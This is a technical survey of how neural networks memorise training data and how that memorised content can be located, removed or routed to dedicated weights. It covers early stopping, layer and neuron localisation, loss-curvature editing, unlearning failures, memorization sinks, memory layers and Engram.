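In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the size of a network's starting weights to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic tasks. In Montanari and Urbani's theory, large starting weights let a network fit the noise without fully learning the hidden direction. Whether learning and memorising happen at separate times therefore depends partly on how engineers set up the network.

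### When stopping early helps

Early stopping means ending training when the error on a held-out validation set stops falling. It works well when a network learns the shared pattern much faster than it fits individual examples, as on image datasets with many wrong labels. It also works well for diffusion models with large training sets, which produce good images so long before they start copying training images that the exact stopping point hardly matters.

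In a task where the network groks, early stopping prevents the generalisation it is meant to protect. In Power and colleagues' division experiment, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall for good, so stopping when it first rose would have left a network that had not learned the rule. Training indefinitely is no safer, because on noisy data a network may only memorise more.

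Stopping training at the right time keeps the network from fitting wrong labels or reproducing whole images, but the weights may still contain traces of individual examples, because gradient steps add information about their inputs to the weights from the start of training.

Stopping training before a network memorises wrong labels is most harmful for rare examples. A correctly labelled photograph that is the only one of its kind has no similar examples to reinforce its gradient, so the network tends to fit it late, along with the wrong labels. Stopping early therefore also keeps the network from learning correct labels that would have helped with similar inputs later, which can lower accuracy by several percentage points in Feldman's long-tailed data. Early-learning regularisation has the same problem, because it reinforces the network's early prediction even where that prediction is wrong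 and the unusual label is right. Liu and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that train only on examples with a low early loss, because these methods favour easy examples and may not select a set varied enough for the network to generalise well.

Stopping early therefore improves accuracy if most of the examples the network fits late are mislabelled, but training for longer is better if most are rare but correctly labelled, as in a carefully checked dataset with a long tail. Validation error measures only the net effect averaged over all examples, so it can be at its lowest while the network still performs badly on small groups. Anyone who cares about those groups needs to measure the network's accuracy on them separately before deciding when to stop.

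## Whether memorised examples can be located and removed after training

If a trained network has memorised a wrong label or someone's phone number, its developers may want to delete that content without retraining the network from scratch. To do this, they need to know which weights store it. A claim to have found those weights has to pass a removal test, in which deleting them should destroy recall of the chosen examples and leave performance on new data intact. Either result alone is weak evidence, because setting every weight to zero also destroys recall, and deleting weights the network never uses also leaves performance intact.

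The part of a network identified as storing a memorised example can be a layer, a neuron or a direction in weight space. A neuron is a single unit with its incoming and outgoing weights. In convolutional networks, researchers usually remove a whole channel, the output of one filter. A direction is a pattern of changes to many weights, such as the scaled copy of an input that a gradient step adds to a linear model's weights.

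### Layers

In 2021, Baldock and colleagues and Stephenson and colleagues both concluded that image networks learn general features in their early layers and memorise mislabelled examples in the last few. The clearest support for this view comes from a variant of the random-label experiment. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with random labels, but added data augmentation, so that at every step the network saw a newly cropped, flipped, recoloured or blended version of each photograph. They then took the features just below a small final block and classified each test photograph by a vote among the true labels of the 20 training photographs with the most similar features.

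| Training of the network | Accuracy of the vote on true classes |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels, with augmentation | 91.3% |

With augmentation, the network still fitted every random label, but only in the final block. A vote based on that block's features reproduced the random labels but did no better than guessing on the true classes. Features from earlier layers predicted the true classes better than guessing and did not reproduce the random labels. In this case, discarding the whole final block therefore removes the memorised labels and keeps useful features.

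Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the division to limited capacity. Augmentation turns each photograph into so many variants that the network cannot memorise them separately, so it has to learn what they have in common. Without augmentation, training on random labels left the features worse than those of an untrained network. The experiment used only random labels, so it doesn't show where a network stores exceptions to a rule.

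In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn a rule and exceptions together. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with 10 percent of the labels wrong, and first compared the gradients from correct and wrong labels in each layer. In every layer, the gradient from the wrong labels was about as large as the gradient from the correct ones, which were nine times as numerous, and pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

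They take this as a sign that fitting wrong labels interferes with learning the correct ones. But the total gradient was much smaller than either part, so the two parts had to be nearly equal and opposite. The same pattern would appear in any layer where training had almost balanced the two groups, so it is little evidence of where the wrong labels are stored.

They also changed layers directly. In layer rewinding, they replaced one layer of the trained network with the same layer from earlier in training. The network had fitted fewer than 20 percent of the wrong labels by its 30th pass through the data, yet rewinding its final layers to before that point hardly affected its recall of those labels. The layers that did affect recall differed between networks, and they mattered for correctly labelled examples too.

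In layer retraining, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers, the network again reproduced nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised, although the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce them. Poor recall after retraining would not prove that the other layers lacked this information, because retraining may settle on different weights. During retraining of one layer in an MNIST network, recall of the wrong labels rose above 70 percent but ended below 10 percent.

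Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, extended the search to language. They fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment or topic of a text, after changing 15 percent of the labels. They used four methods to find the layers that memorised the wrong labels, and first checked each method on models they had forced to memorise in two known layers. Layer retraining worked almost perfectly, as did layer swapping, which replaces layers with those of a model trained on the original labels. Of the other two methods, one used gradients and the other used small classifiers that try to detect mislabelled examples from a layer's output. Both picked a correct layer only slightly more than 60 percent of the time.

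In ordinary fine-tuning, changing any one layer usually made a model forget less than 15 percent of the wrong labels. On the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, they had to change between 7 and 10 of the 12 layers to make a model forget them all. The internal representation of a mislabelled text started near its true class and drifted towards the assigned class over many layers. Replacing the lower six layers stopped this drift on every task, while replacing the upper six stopped it on only a few. The better a model generalised on a task, the later the drift tended to occur.

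This drift probably explains why a retrained layer can reproduce labels it was never trained on, since the layers below it have already moved the example part of the way toward those labels. Swapping layers preserved the correct predictions, with an average error of 0.3 percent on correctly labelled training examples. But half a network is too large to count as a location, and swapping requires a second model trained on the correct labels.

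### Neurons

Maini and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of channels whose removal would change a network's prediction for one image. They repeatedly removed the channel that mattered most for that image and least for a random batch of others. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, they had to remove an average of 5.1 channels to change the prediction for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the channels for a mislabelled image also did less damage to accuracy on the rest of the training set. The channels came from a similar mix of layers for both kinds of image.

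These results show that memorised predictions are fragile, but not that five channels store each one. A mislabelled photograph still looks like its true class, so a small disturbance may be enough to reverse the prediction. Nor can the channels be exclusive to single images. The training set contained 5,000 wrong labels, which would need about 25,000 separate channels, many times more than a ResNet-9 has. (Another of their experiments, example-tied dropout, assigns neurons to examples before training instead of searching for them afterwards.)

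Similarly, *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) reports that removing small parts of an image generator greatly reduced its output of copyrighted content, with a slight trade-off.

A stricter approach is to divide all of a network's neurons into a generalising set and a memorising set. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* does this for two-layer networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113 with some wrong labels. The researchers ranked neurons by the largest contribution each could make to an output. The generalising set was the group from the top of the ranking with the highest accuracy on held-out equations. The memorising set was the smallest group from the bottom that could still reproduce the wrong labels. The two sets did not overlap in sufficiently wide networks.

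The split between generalising and memorising neurons was not clean. Keeping only the generalising neurons improved test accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but another method improved it much more on the same networks. In a network that has learned modular addition, each neuron's weights for the numbers 0 to 112 rise and fall in a regular wave. The second method kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and discarded the rest. Even with 80 percent of the training labels wrong, the filtered network had almost perfect test accuracy, while the discarded part could still largely reproduce the wrong labels.

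The same neurons therefore contained both the rule and the memorised labels, but at different frequencies. Filtering also helped in a transformer trained on modular addition, where keeping only 20 frequencies in the output layer reduced recall of the wrong labels from 100 to 36.8 percent and raised test accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8 percent. But the method works only if we already know that the rule consists of waves, and nobody has a comparable description of the rules for recognising cats or writing English.

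### Loss curvature

Loss curvature can be used to look for suitable directions without knowing the rule. It measures how sharply the training error rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a linear model with the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$, the curvature along a single weight is the square of the matching input entry. Suppose each of 100 training examples has a 1 in the first entry, a 3 in an entry of its own, and zeros elsewhere.

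| Weight | Curvature for one example | Average curvature over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 |
| An example's own | 9 for that example, 0 for the others | 0.09 |

The correct label is always 1, but one example is mislabelled as $-1$. The model can fit every label with a shared weight of 1, a weight of $-2/3$ for the mislabelled example's own entry, and zeros elsewhere. If we delete every weight with low average curvature, only the shared weight remains. The model then predicts the correct label, 1, for every example, including the mislabelled one.

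Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use this averaging effect to explain an apparent contradiction with earlier studies, which found unusually high curvature around individual memorised examples. The loss on each of those examples curves sharply in its own direction, but that direction is flat for almost all the others, so the average curvature is low. Directions that many examples share are moderately sharp for all of them, so their average curvature stays higher.

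The main risk, which also appears in the toy model, is that the same procedure would delete a correct and useful fact stored in an example's own weight, because that weight's average curvature would be just as low.

A related measure is the curvature of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a diffusion model begins to memorise at about the time this curvature starts to differ between training and validation images. However, the curvature at a single image does not show how many copies of it were in the training set.

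For classifiers and language models, researchers usually compute the Fisher information,

$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c} p_w(c \mid x_i) \, \nabla_w \log p_w(c \mid x_i) \, \nabla_w \log p_w(c \mid x_i)^\top$$

where $p_w(c \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $c$. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions change when its weights move, and approximates the average curvature of the loss. It needs no training labels, because it uses the model's own probabilities. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature in that direction.

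### Removing low-curvature components

The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute for a language model. Merullo and colleagues approximated it separately for each weight matrix $W$. They recorded the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output, and found the main directions of each, $v_j$ for the inputs and $u_i$ for the gradients. They then rewrote the matrix as

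$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} \, u_i v_j^\top$$

The curvature of each component is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of the gradients along $u_i$ and $\mu_j$ measures the strength of the inputs along $v_j$. The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

One experiment used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, trained on ImageNet with 10 percent of the labels wrong. Editing two of its layers reduced recall of the wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. The model then gave the true labels for 66.5 percent of those images, up from 10.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The edit therefore passes both halves of the removal test, although the same kind of model trained without wrong labels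 reached 77.2 percent on new images.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B. They gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorised and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. They also tested whether it produced the last eight tokens of historical quotations. They measured performance on new text by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if there were 20 equally likely next tokens.

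| Edit | Recall of training passages | Recall of quotations | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Smallest singular components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove. It worked much less well on the quotations, which were not on the list. The curvature method used memorised text only to choose which layers to edit, so its success with both kinds of text suggests that different memorised passages use similar parts of the weights.

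The third row complicates this explanation, because removing the smallest singular components worked about as well as using curvature. Singular components are the pieces of a matrix ranked by how much they contribute to it, and finding them requires no data. The evidence for curvature is better in the vision transformer, where removing small singular components restored fewer true labels and barely improved accuracy on new images.

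In the language model, the edit fails the second half of the removal test, since perplexity rose by 20 percent. The damage also varied greatly between abilities:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

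In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, it kept most of its accuracy for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. The toy model would predict this drop for facts that few training examples share.

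Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether arithmetic suffered because the model had memorised particular sums or because exact calculation depends on rarely used directions. Low average curvature is therefore stronger evidence that the model rarely uses a direction than that it uses the direction for memorising.

### How the separation depends on the data

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, studied networks small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 directions with the highest curvature in the first layer, the network was almost as accurate as before on real photographs but recognised fewer than 30 percent of the noise images. Doing the same in the last layer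 did not separate the photographs from the noise images, however many directions they kept.

They then trained a network on real photographs with 10 percent of the labels wrong. When they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled photographs only, the top directions across the whole network favoured the true classes. When they used a sample of the full training set, including wrong labels, this was true only in some layers and not for the network as a whole. The method therefore works best when the user already knows which labels are right.

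Wrong labels may be harder to isolate than noise images because a mislabelled photograph has the same shapes and textures as a correctly labelled one. In the first layer, noise images contributed mainly to the low-curvature directions, while mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion to all directions.

Bernstein and colleagues also solved a linear model that shows what removal can gain and lose. Each input has $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, which are random numbers that help identify an example but have no connection with its correct label. Regression on $n$ examples with noisy labels fits part of the noise through the barcode weights. Deleting those weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new data by

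$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 200 barcode features, the saving is about $0.25\sigma^2$.

This assumes that we know which weights belong to the barcodes. If the directions have to be found from the data, an informative feature cannot be distinguished from the barcodes unless its variance is more than about $1 + \sqrt{d/(n-r)}$ times theirs, or 1.45 times in this example. It is therefore best to keep all the low-variance directions when few labels are wrong, but removing some of them helps when more labels are wrong.

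Removal can also recover a general ability that a network has lost. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt. When there were few training rules, the transformers first learned to handle new rules and later memorised the training ones. Keeping only the top directions in one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to an attention layer made performance worse.

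All these edits remove memorised content in bulk. To target a single image in the ResNet-20, Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix for that image alone and deleted its top directions. When the target was a mislabelled image, the network then gave it its true label more often than its wrong one. Deleting nine directions for one mislabelled image was quite selective, since overall recall of the wrong labels remained at 99.8 percent. Deleting nine directions for one noise image was not selective, and reduced recall of the whole set of noise images to 75.6 percent.

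### Verbatim text and general language ability

Long passages of text may be harder to isolate than labels. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained pairs of Pythia models from the same starting point and on almost the same data, but only one model in each pair was also trained many times on a set of new passages. In the smallest pairs, the model trained without the new passages could still predict about a quarter of the tokens in the passages that the other had memorised.

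For the remaining tokens, internal activations were copied from the model that had memorised a passage into a second model that had not. At some layers, this made the second model produce the next memorised token. In most layers, more than half of these successes still occurred when the second model used its own weights for that layer's attention or MLP. Those weights had never been trained on the passage, so their computation must have come from general language learning. A few early layers had lower rates, around 30 percent, and probably store some of the memorised content. Copying activations at a single layer never produced more than the first few tokens of a passage.

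Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorisation depends on a model's general abilities, and so will be very hard to remove without harming them. Results from OLMo-2 partly support this, since removing most recitation also made the model worse at predicting new text. But the results also show that an edit can suppress recitation much more than reasoning.

However, exact recall is easy to disrupt. If an edit gave each token an independent 7 percent chance of being wrong, the model would reproduce only about 3 percent of memorised 48-token passages exactly. A model that no longer reproduces a passage exactly may therefore still contain most of it.

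To check for this, Huang and colleagues tested edited models with many altered prompts, such as ones that started or ended at a different point in the passage, and recorded the longest match with the memorised text. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test.

| Method | Model | Tokens matched, original prompt | Tokens matched, shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to raise the loss on the passage | GPT-Neo 125M | 19 | 35 |
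| Fine-tuning a few weights | GPT-Neo 125M | 23 | 36 |
| Removing neurons | GPT-Neo 125M | 4 | 14 |
| BalancedSubnet | OLMo-2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Removing low-curvature components | OLMo-2 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

Some increase is expected because the altered prompts give the model many attempts. But with the two fine-tuning methods in the table, the share of passages that Huang and colleagues could extract in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. Removing neurons was more robust to the altered prompts, though the model often responded to them with repetitive text.

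### Deleted content that can be recovered

Developers who want a model to forget particular data often use unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on them. Studies from 2026 found several ways in which the content can survive:

- *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often still work it out from related facts.
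- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that later fine-tuning on harmless data can bring forgotten content back.
- *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) finds that a simple linear classifier can still read information about the forgotten data from a model's internal activations.
- *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that after unlearning one example, language models can still answer questions based on similar examples.

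A deleted fact can reappear even if the model has lost its stored copy, because the model may infer it from related facts. Content that returns after training on unrelated data is more likely to have remained in the weights. Merullo and colleagues expect their own method to have this weakness and do not claim to have removed memories completely.

When a deletion fails, it is hard to tell why without knowing where the content was stored. *LACUNA* (2026) trains models to store invented personal details in a chosen 5 percent of their weights, so that deletion can be tested with the location known. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights could not memorise the details reliably when limited to 1 or 2 percent of their weights.

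For some examples, no deletion can fully pass the removal test. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that networks retrained without the most useful memorised images are less accurate on new images. Deleting everything those images contributed to a trained network should cause a similar loss of accuracy. If accuracy on new data stayed the same, some of their influence would probably still be in the weights.

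## Training methods that direct memorised content to chosen weights

Deleting memorised content is easier if developers know in advance which weights will hold it. Goel and colleagues' theoretical memory layer gives every training example its own row, which would take far too many weights in practice. Maini and colleagues tried an arrangement that needs fewer weights, using the same kind of image network in which they had searched for memorised labels.

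### Example-tied dropout

Example-tied dropout silences units according to the example that the network is processing, instead of at random:

1. In each layer, a fixed share $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the neurons stays active for every example. These are the generalisation neurons.
2. Each training example gets a small, fixed subset of the remaining neurons, whose size is set by $p_{\text{mem}}$. These are its memorisation neurons. The subsets must overlap, because there are far more examples than neurons.
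3. Whenever an example comes up in training, the network uses the generalisation neurons and that example's memorisation neurons.
4. At test time, the network uses only the generalisation neurons.

Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks on data with 10 percent of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after they switched off the memorisation neurons.

| Dataset | Recall of wrong labels | Accuracy on correct training labels | Test accuracy |
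|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The networks now recall very few of the wrong labels. A network with 82.7 percent test accuracy gets 17.3 percent of images wrong. If it spreads those mistakes evenly over the nine other classes, it will give a mislabelled image its assigned wrong label about 1.9 percent of the time by chance. The same calculation gives 0.1 percent for MNIST and 1.2 percent for SVHN, so all three networks come close to one never trained on the wrong labels.

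Ordinary dropout and a sparse network, both set to a share of 40 percent, still fitted at least 99.5 percent of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10, so having fewer active neurons does not explain the result.

The method also makes the network forget unusual examples. On CIFAR-10, it forgot about 4,100 of the 45,000 training images that kept their original labels. Most of these were ambiguous, exceptional or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Like early stopping, the method cannot distinguish wrong labels from rare but correct ones. Test accuracy still rose, because forgetting 5,000 wrong labels helped more than forgetting the rare images hurt.

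Adding generalisation neurons improves accuracy but weakens the separation. With $p_{\text{mem}} = 0.2$, raising $p_{\text{gen}}$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy on correct training labels from 86.9 to 95.0 percent, and recall of wrong labels from 2.8 to 6.9 percent. The generalisation neurons also retain some information about individual examples, since they are more accurate on correctly labelled training images than on test images.

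### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, adapted the idea to language models trained many times on some texts. They argue that ordinary training tends to mix memorised text with general ability. For a two-layer linear network, they prove under certain assumptions that gradient descent does not store a repeated text in a separate direction, because altering directions already in use requires smaller weights.

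An initial attempt to force a separation used gradient masking, so that repeated texts could change only the neurons set aside for memorisation and all other texts could change only the rest. The resulting model predicted new text worse than an ordinary one, partly because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts. Deleting the memorisation neurons made its predictions worse still.

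The second problem is that the general neurons come to depend on the memorisation neurons, which remain active on every text, even when the gradient cannot change them. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. If the memorisation neurons contribute 0.3 to an output that should be 1, training adjusts the general neurons to contribute the other 0.7, so deleting the memorisation neurons leaves an error of 0.3.

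Memorization Sinks avoids the strict division. In the main small-scale experiment, all texts shared 70 percent of the neurons in each MLP's hidden layer, and the other 30 percent formed a pool of "sinks". Each text's identifier, which can be a hash (a number computed from its tokens), determines which 30 percent of the pool the text activates, so every repetition activates the same sinks. With 4,096 hidden neurons per layer, a text activates about 370 of roughly 1,230 sinks and shares about 110 of them with any other given text.

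Repeated text accumulates in the sinks because other texts disturb them less often. Suppose a text comes up every 40 steps. Each time, the gradient step strengthens its memorised continuation by 1 unit in both the shared neurons and its sinks. Each step on another text weakens it by 0.02 in whichever neurons are active. Over 40 steps, the gains are

$$\text{shared neurons: } 1 - 39 \times 0.02 = 0.22$$

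$$\text{sinks: } 1 - 0.3 \times 39 \times 0.02 \approx 0.77$$

Ghosal and colleagues prove a result of this form for a simplified layer. The sinks also protect the shared neurons indirectly, because once the sinks predict a text well, its loss is low and its gradients are small.

The test used a model with 344 million weights, trained on 100 short stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. An ordinary model reached almost zero loss on the repeated stories. After its sinks were removed, the model trained with the method had about 66 percent of the loss on those stories that a model that had not memorised them had. It predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories.

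Ghosal and colleagues then trained a 360-million-weight model on 1 billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-weight model on 2 billion, mostly general text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and new ones. Both models predicted new stories about as well as, or better than, models that had seen each story only once. But much of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had probably memorised some of the repeated stories too. The researchers did not test whether a determined attacker could still extract the memorised text.

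The method depends on recognising repetitions. It still worked when 10 percent of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but did much worse at 50 percent. A hash of the exact tokens would give a slightly edited copy a new identifier, so near-duplicates could be a problem in web data.

### Storage and reasoning need different resources

Both methods aim to discard what the network has memorised, but developers of language models often want to keep it because it includes facts that users ask about. If recalling a fact takes less computation per token than reasoning does, they can add storage without adding much computation.

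Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mixture of Parrots* with mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Adding experts increases the total number of weights but not the number active for each token.

In one experiment, models memorised phone books of random names and numbers. The largest book a model could recall with 90 percent accuracy depended on its total number of weights, regardless of how many were active. In another, models had to find the shortest path between two points in graphs of 50 points. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of active weights, and adding experts did not consistently help. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model that is too narrow can't solve a related path problem, no matter how many experts it has.

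The same contrast appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Factual accuracy rose with the total number of weights, but adding experts improved common-sense reasoning and mathematics less than adding width did. The same experts handle both facts and reasoning, so they are not a separate memory.

### Layers built for storage

A memory layer contains a large table of trainable keys and values. It turns each token's internal representation into a query, finds the few keys that match it best, and returns a weighted sum of their values. A gradient step changes only the values the layer just read. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made very large tables practical.

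The layer splits the query in two and matches each half against its own short list of half-keys, so it doesn't have to compare the query with every key. Two lists of 4,096 half-keys each form 16.8 million keys.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, added as many as 128 billion memory weights to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 32.6 to 62.1, while its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, rose only from 72.7 to 77.3. Replacing more than about three MLPs with memory layers made the model worse, so the memory layers could not do everything the MLPs did.

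### Reading and writing in Engram

Engram is a table of short phrases that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built into models at DeepSeek and Peking University. Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales" and each word is one token. Engram then reads its table as follows:

1. It takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales", ignoring differences such as capital letters.
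2. Eight hash functions for each phrase length turn the phrases into 16 row numbers. Two phrases may share one row by accident, but are unlikely to share all eight.
3. It joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$, which is the same wherever the phrase appears.
4. It computes a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that measures how well $e$ fits the context, and adds $\alpha W_V e$ to the token's representation, where $W_V$ is a trained matrix. A small convolution then mixes in nearby tokens.

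Writing is ordinary gradient descent on the rows just read. If $g$ is the gradient at the module's output, then leaving aside the convolution and the effect of $e$ on the gate, the gradient for the rows is

$$\alpha \, W_V^\top g$$

A phrase that doesn't fit its context therefore changes its rows very little. Like the sinks, rows for rare phrases receive few gradients from unrelated text. But every document containing a phrase updates the same rows, so clearing them wouldn't remove only one document.

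Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. All three models in the table trained on 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion weights per token.

| Test | Experts only, 26.7 billion weights | Engram, 26.7 billion | Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
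| GSM8K (word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Compared with an ordinary model of equal size, Engram improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses several early layers to recognise "Princess of Wales" as one person, and that a lookup frees those layers for other work. As evidence, they found that representations in Engram's fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. The table cannot replace computation, though. In smaller models, the best results came from giving the table 20 to 25 percent of the weights that are inactive for any one token.

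When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests and 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model never trained without the table and may have come to depend on it for recognising names. The experts-only model did nearly as well on TriviaQA, so a model can also store the facts without a table.

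Other designs from 2026 vary what the table contains and where it sits in the model. According to *FactorEngram* (2026), STEM looks up single tokens, and LongCat-Flash-Lite adds phrase memory mainly at the model's input. *Memory Grafting* (2026) uses a frozen table from another trained model. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains the memory separately so that developers can swap it or reuse it with other models. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies phrase tables as a component for a major model family.

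### Memories arranged by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) organise storage by topic instead of phrase. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 clusters, divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this to get four levels. Each cluster has its own block of weights. For each document or question, the system fetches the matching blocks and uses them to widen the MLPs of a small "anchor" model. During training, every document updates the anchor model, but only documents from a block's cluster update that block.

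One training example in 17 used a generic block instead of the fetched ones, so the anchor also learned to work without topic-specific memory. On tests of specific knowledge, an anchor of 1.4 billion weights scored 54.9 percent with the fetched blocks and 51.3 percent with the generic block. On tests of common knowledge, it scored 64.5 percent with the fetched blocks and 64.4 percent with the generic block. The fetched memory therefore held mostly specific knowledge.

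Memory improved accuracy most on rare facts. For the elements mentioned least often in the training data, it raised accuracy on atomic numbers from 17 to 83 percent. In a smaller model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70 to 20 percent. This suggests that developers could remove a topic by deleting its memory blocks, although the anchor may retain some knowledge of it.

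### Comparing the methods

Most of these methods encourage separation by controlling which inputs can write to the memory, but they don't stop the shared weights from memorising too.

| Method | Separation | Effect of switching off the memory | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example-tied dropout | Encouraged | Loses wrong labels and some rare correct ones; test accuracy rises slightly | ResNet-9 on small images |
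| Gradient masking | Enforced on weight updates | Predicts new text worse | 344 million weights |
| Memorization Sinks | Encouraged | Loses at least half of the advantage on repeated text; predicts new text about as well as ordinary training | 1.7 billion weights, 2 billion tokens |
| Memory layers (Berges and colleagues) | Encouraged | Not tested | 128 billion weights of memory, 1 trillion tokens |
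| Hierarchical memories | Encouraged | With a generic block instead, loses 3.6 points on specific knowledge and 0.1 on common knowledge | 1.4 billion weights plus a 21-billion-weight bank, 2.2 trillion tokens |
| Engram | Encouraged | Loses 56–71% of factual performance and 7–19% of reading comprehension | 39.5 billion weights, 262 billion tokens |

The damage from switching off a memory may depend on whether the shared weights were ever trained without it. Each sink is inactive for most texts, and Pouransari and colleagues' anchor sometimes trained with only a generic block, but Engram's table was available at every step. The tests of these methods differ too much to settle the question. Training Engram with its table occasionally switched off would test it more directly.
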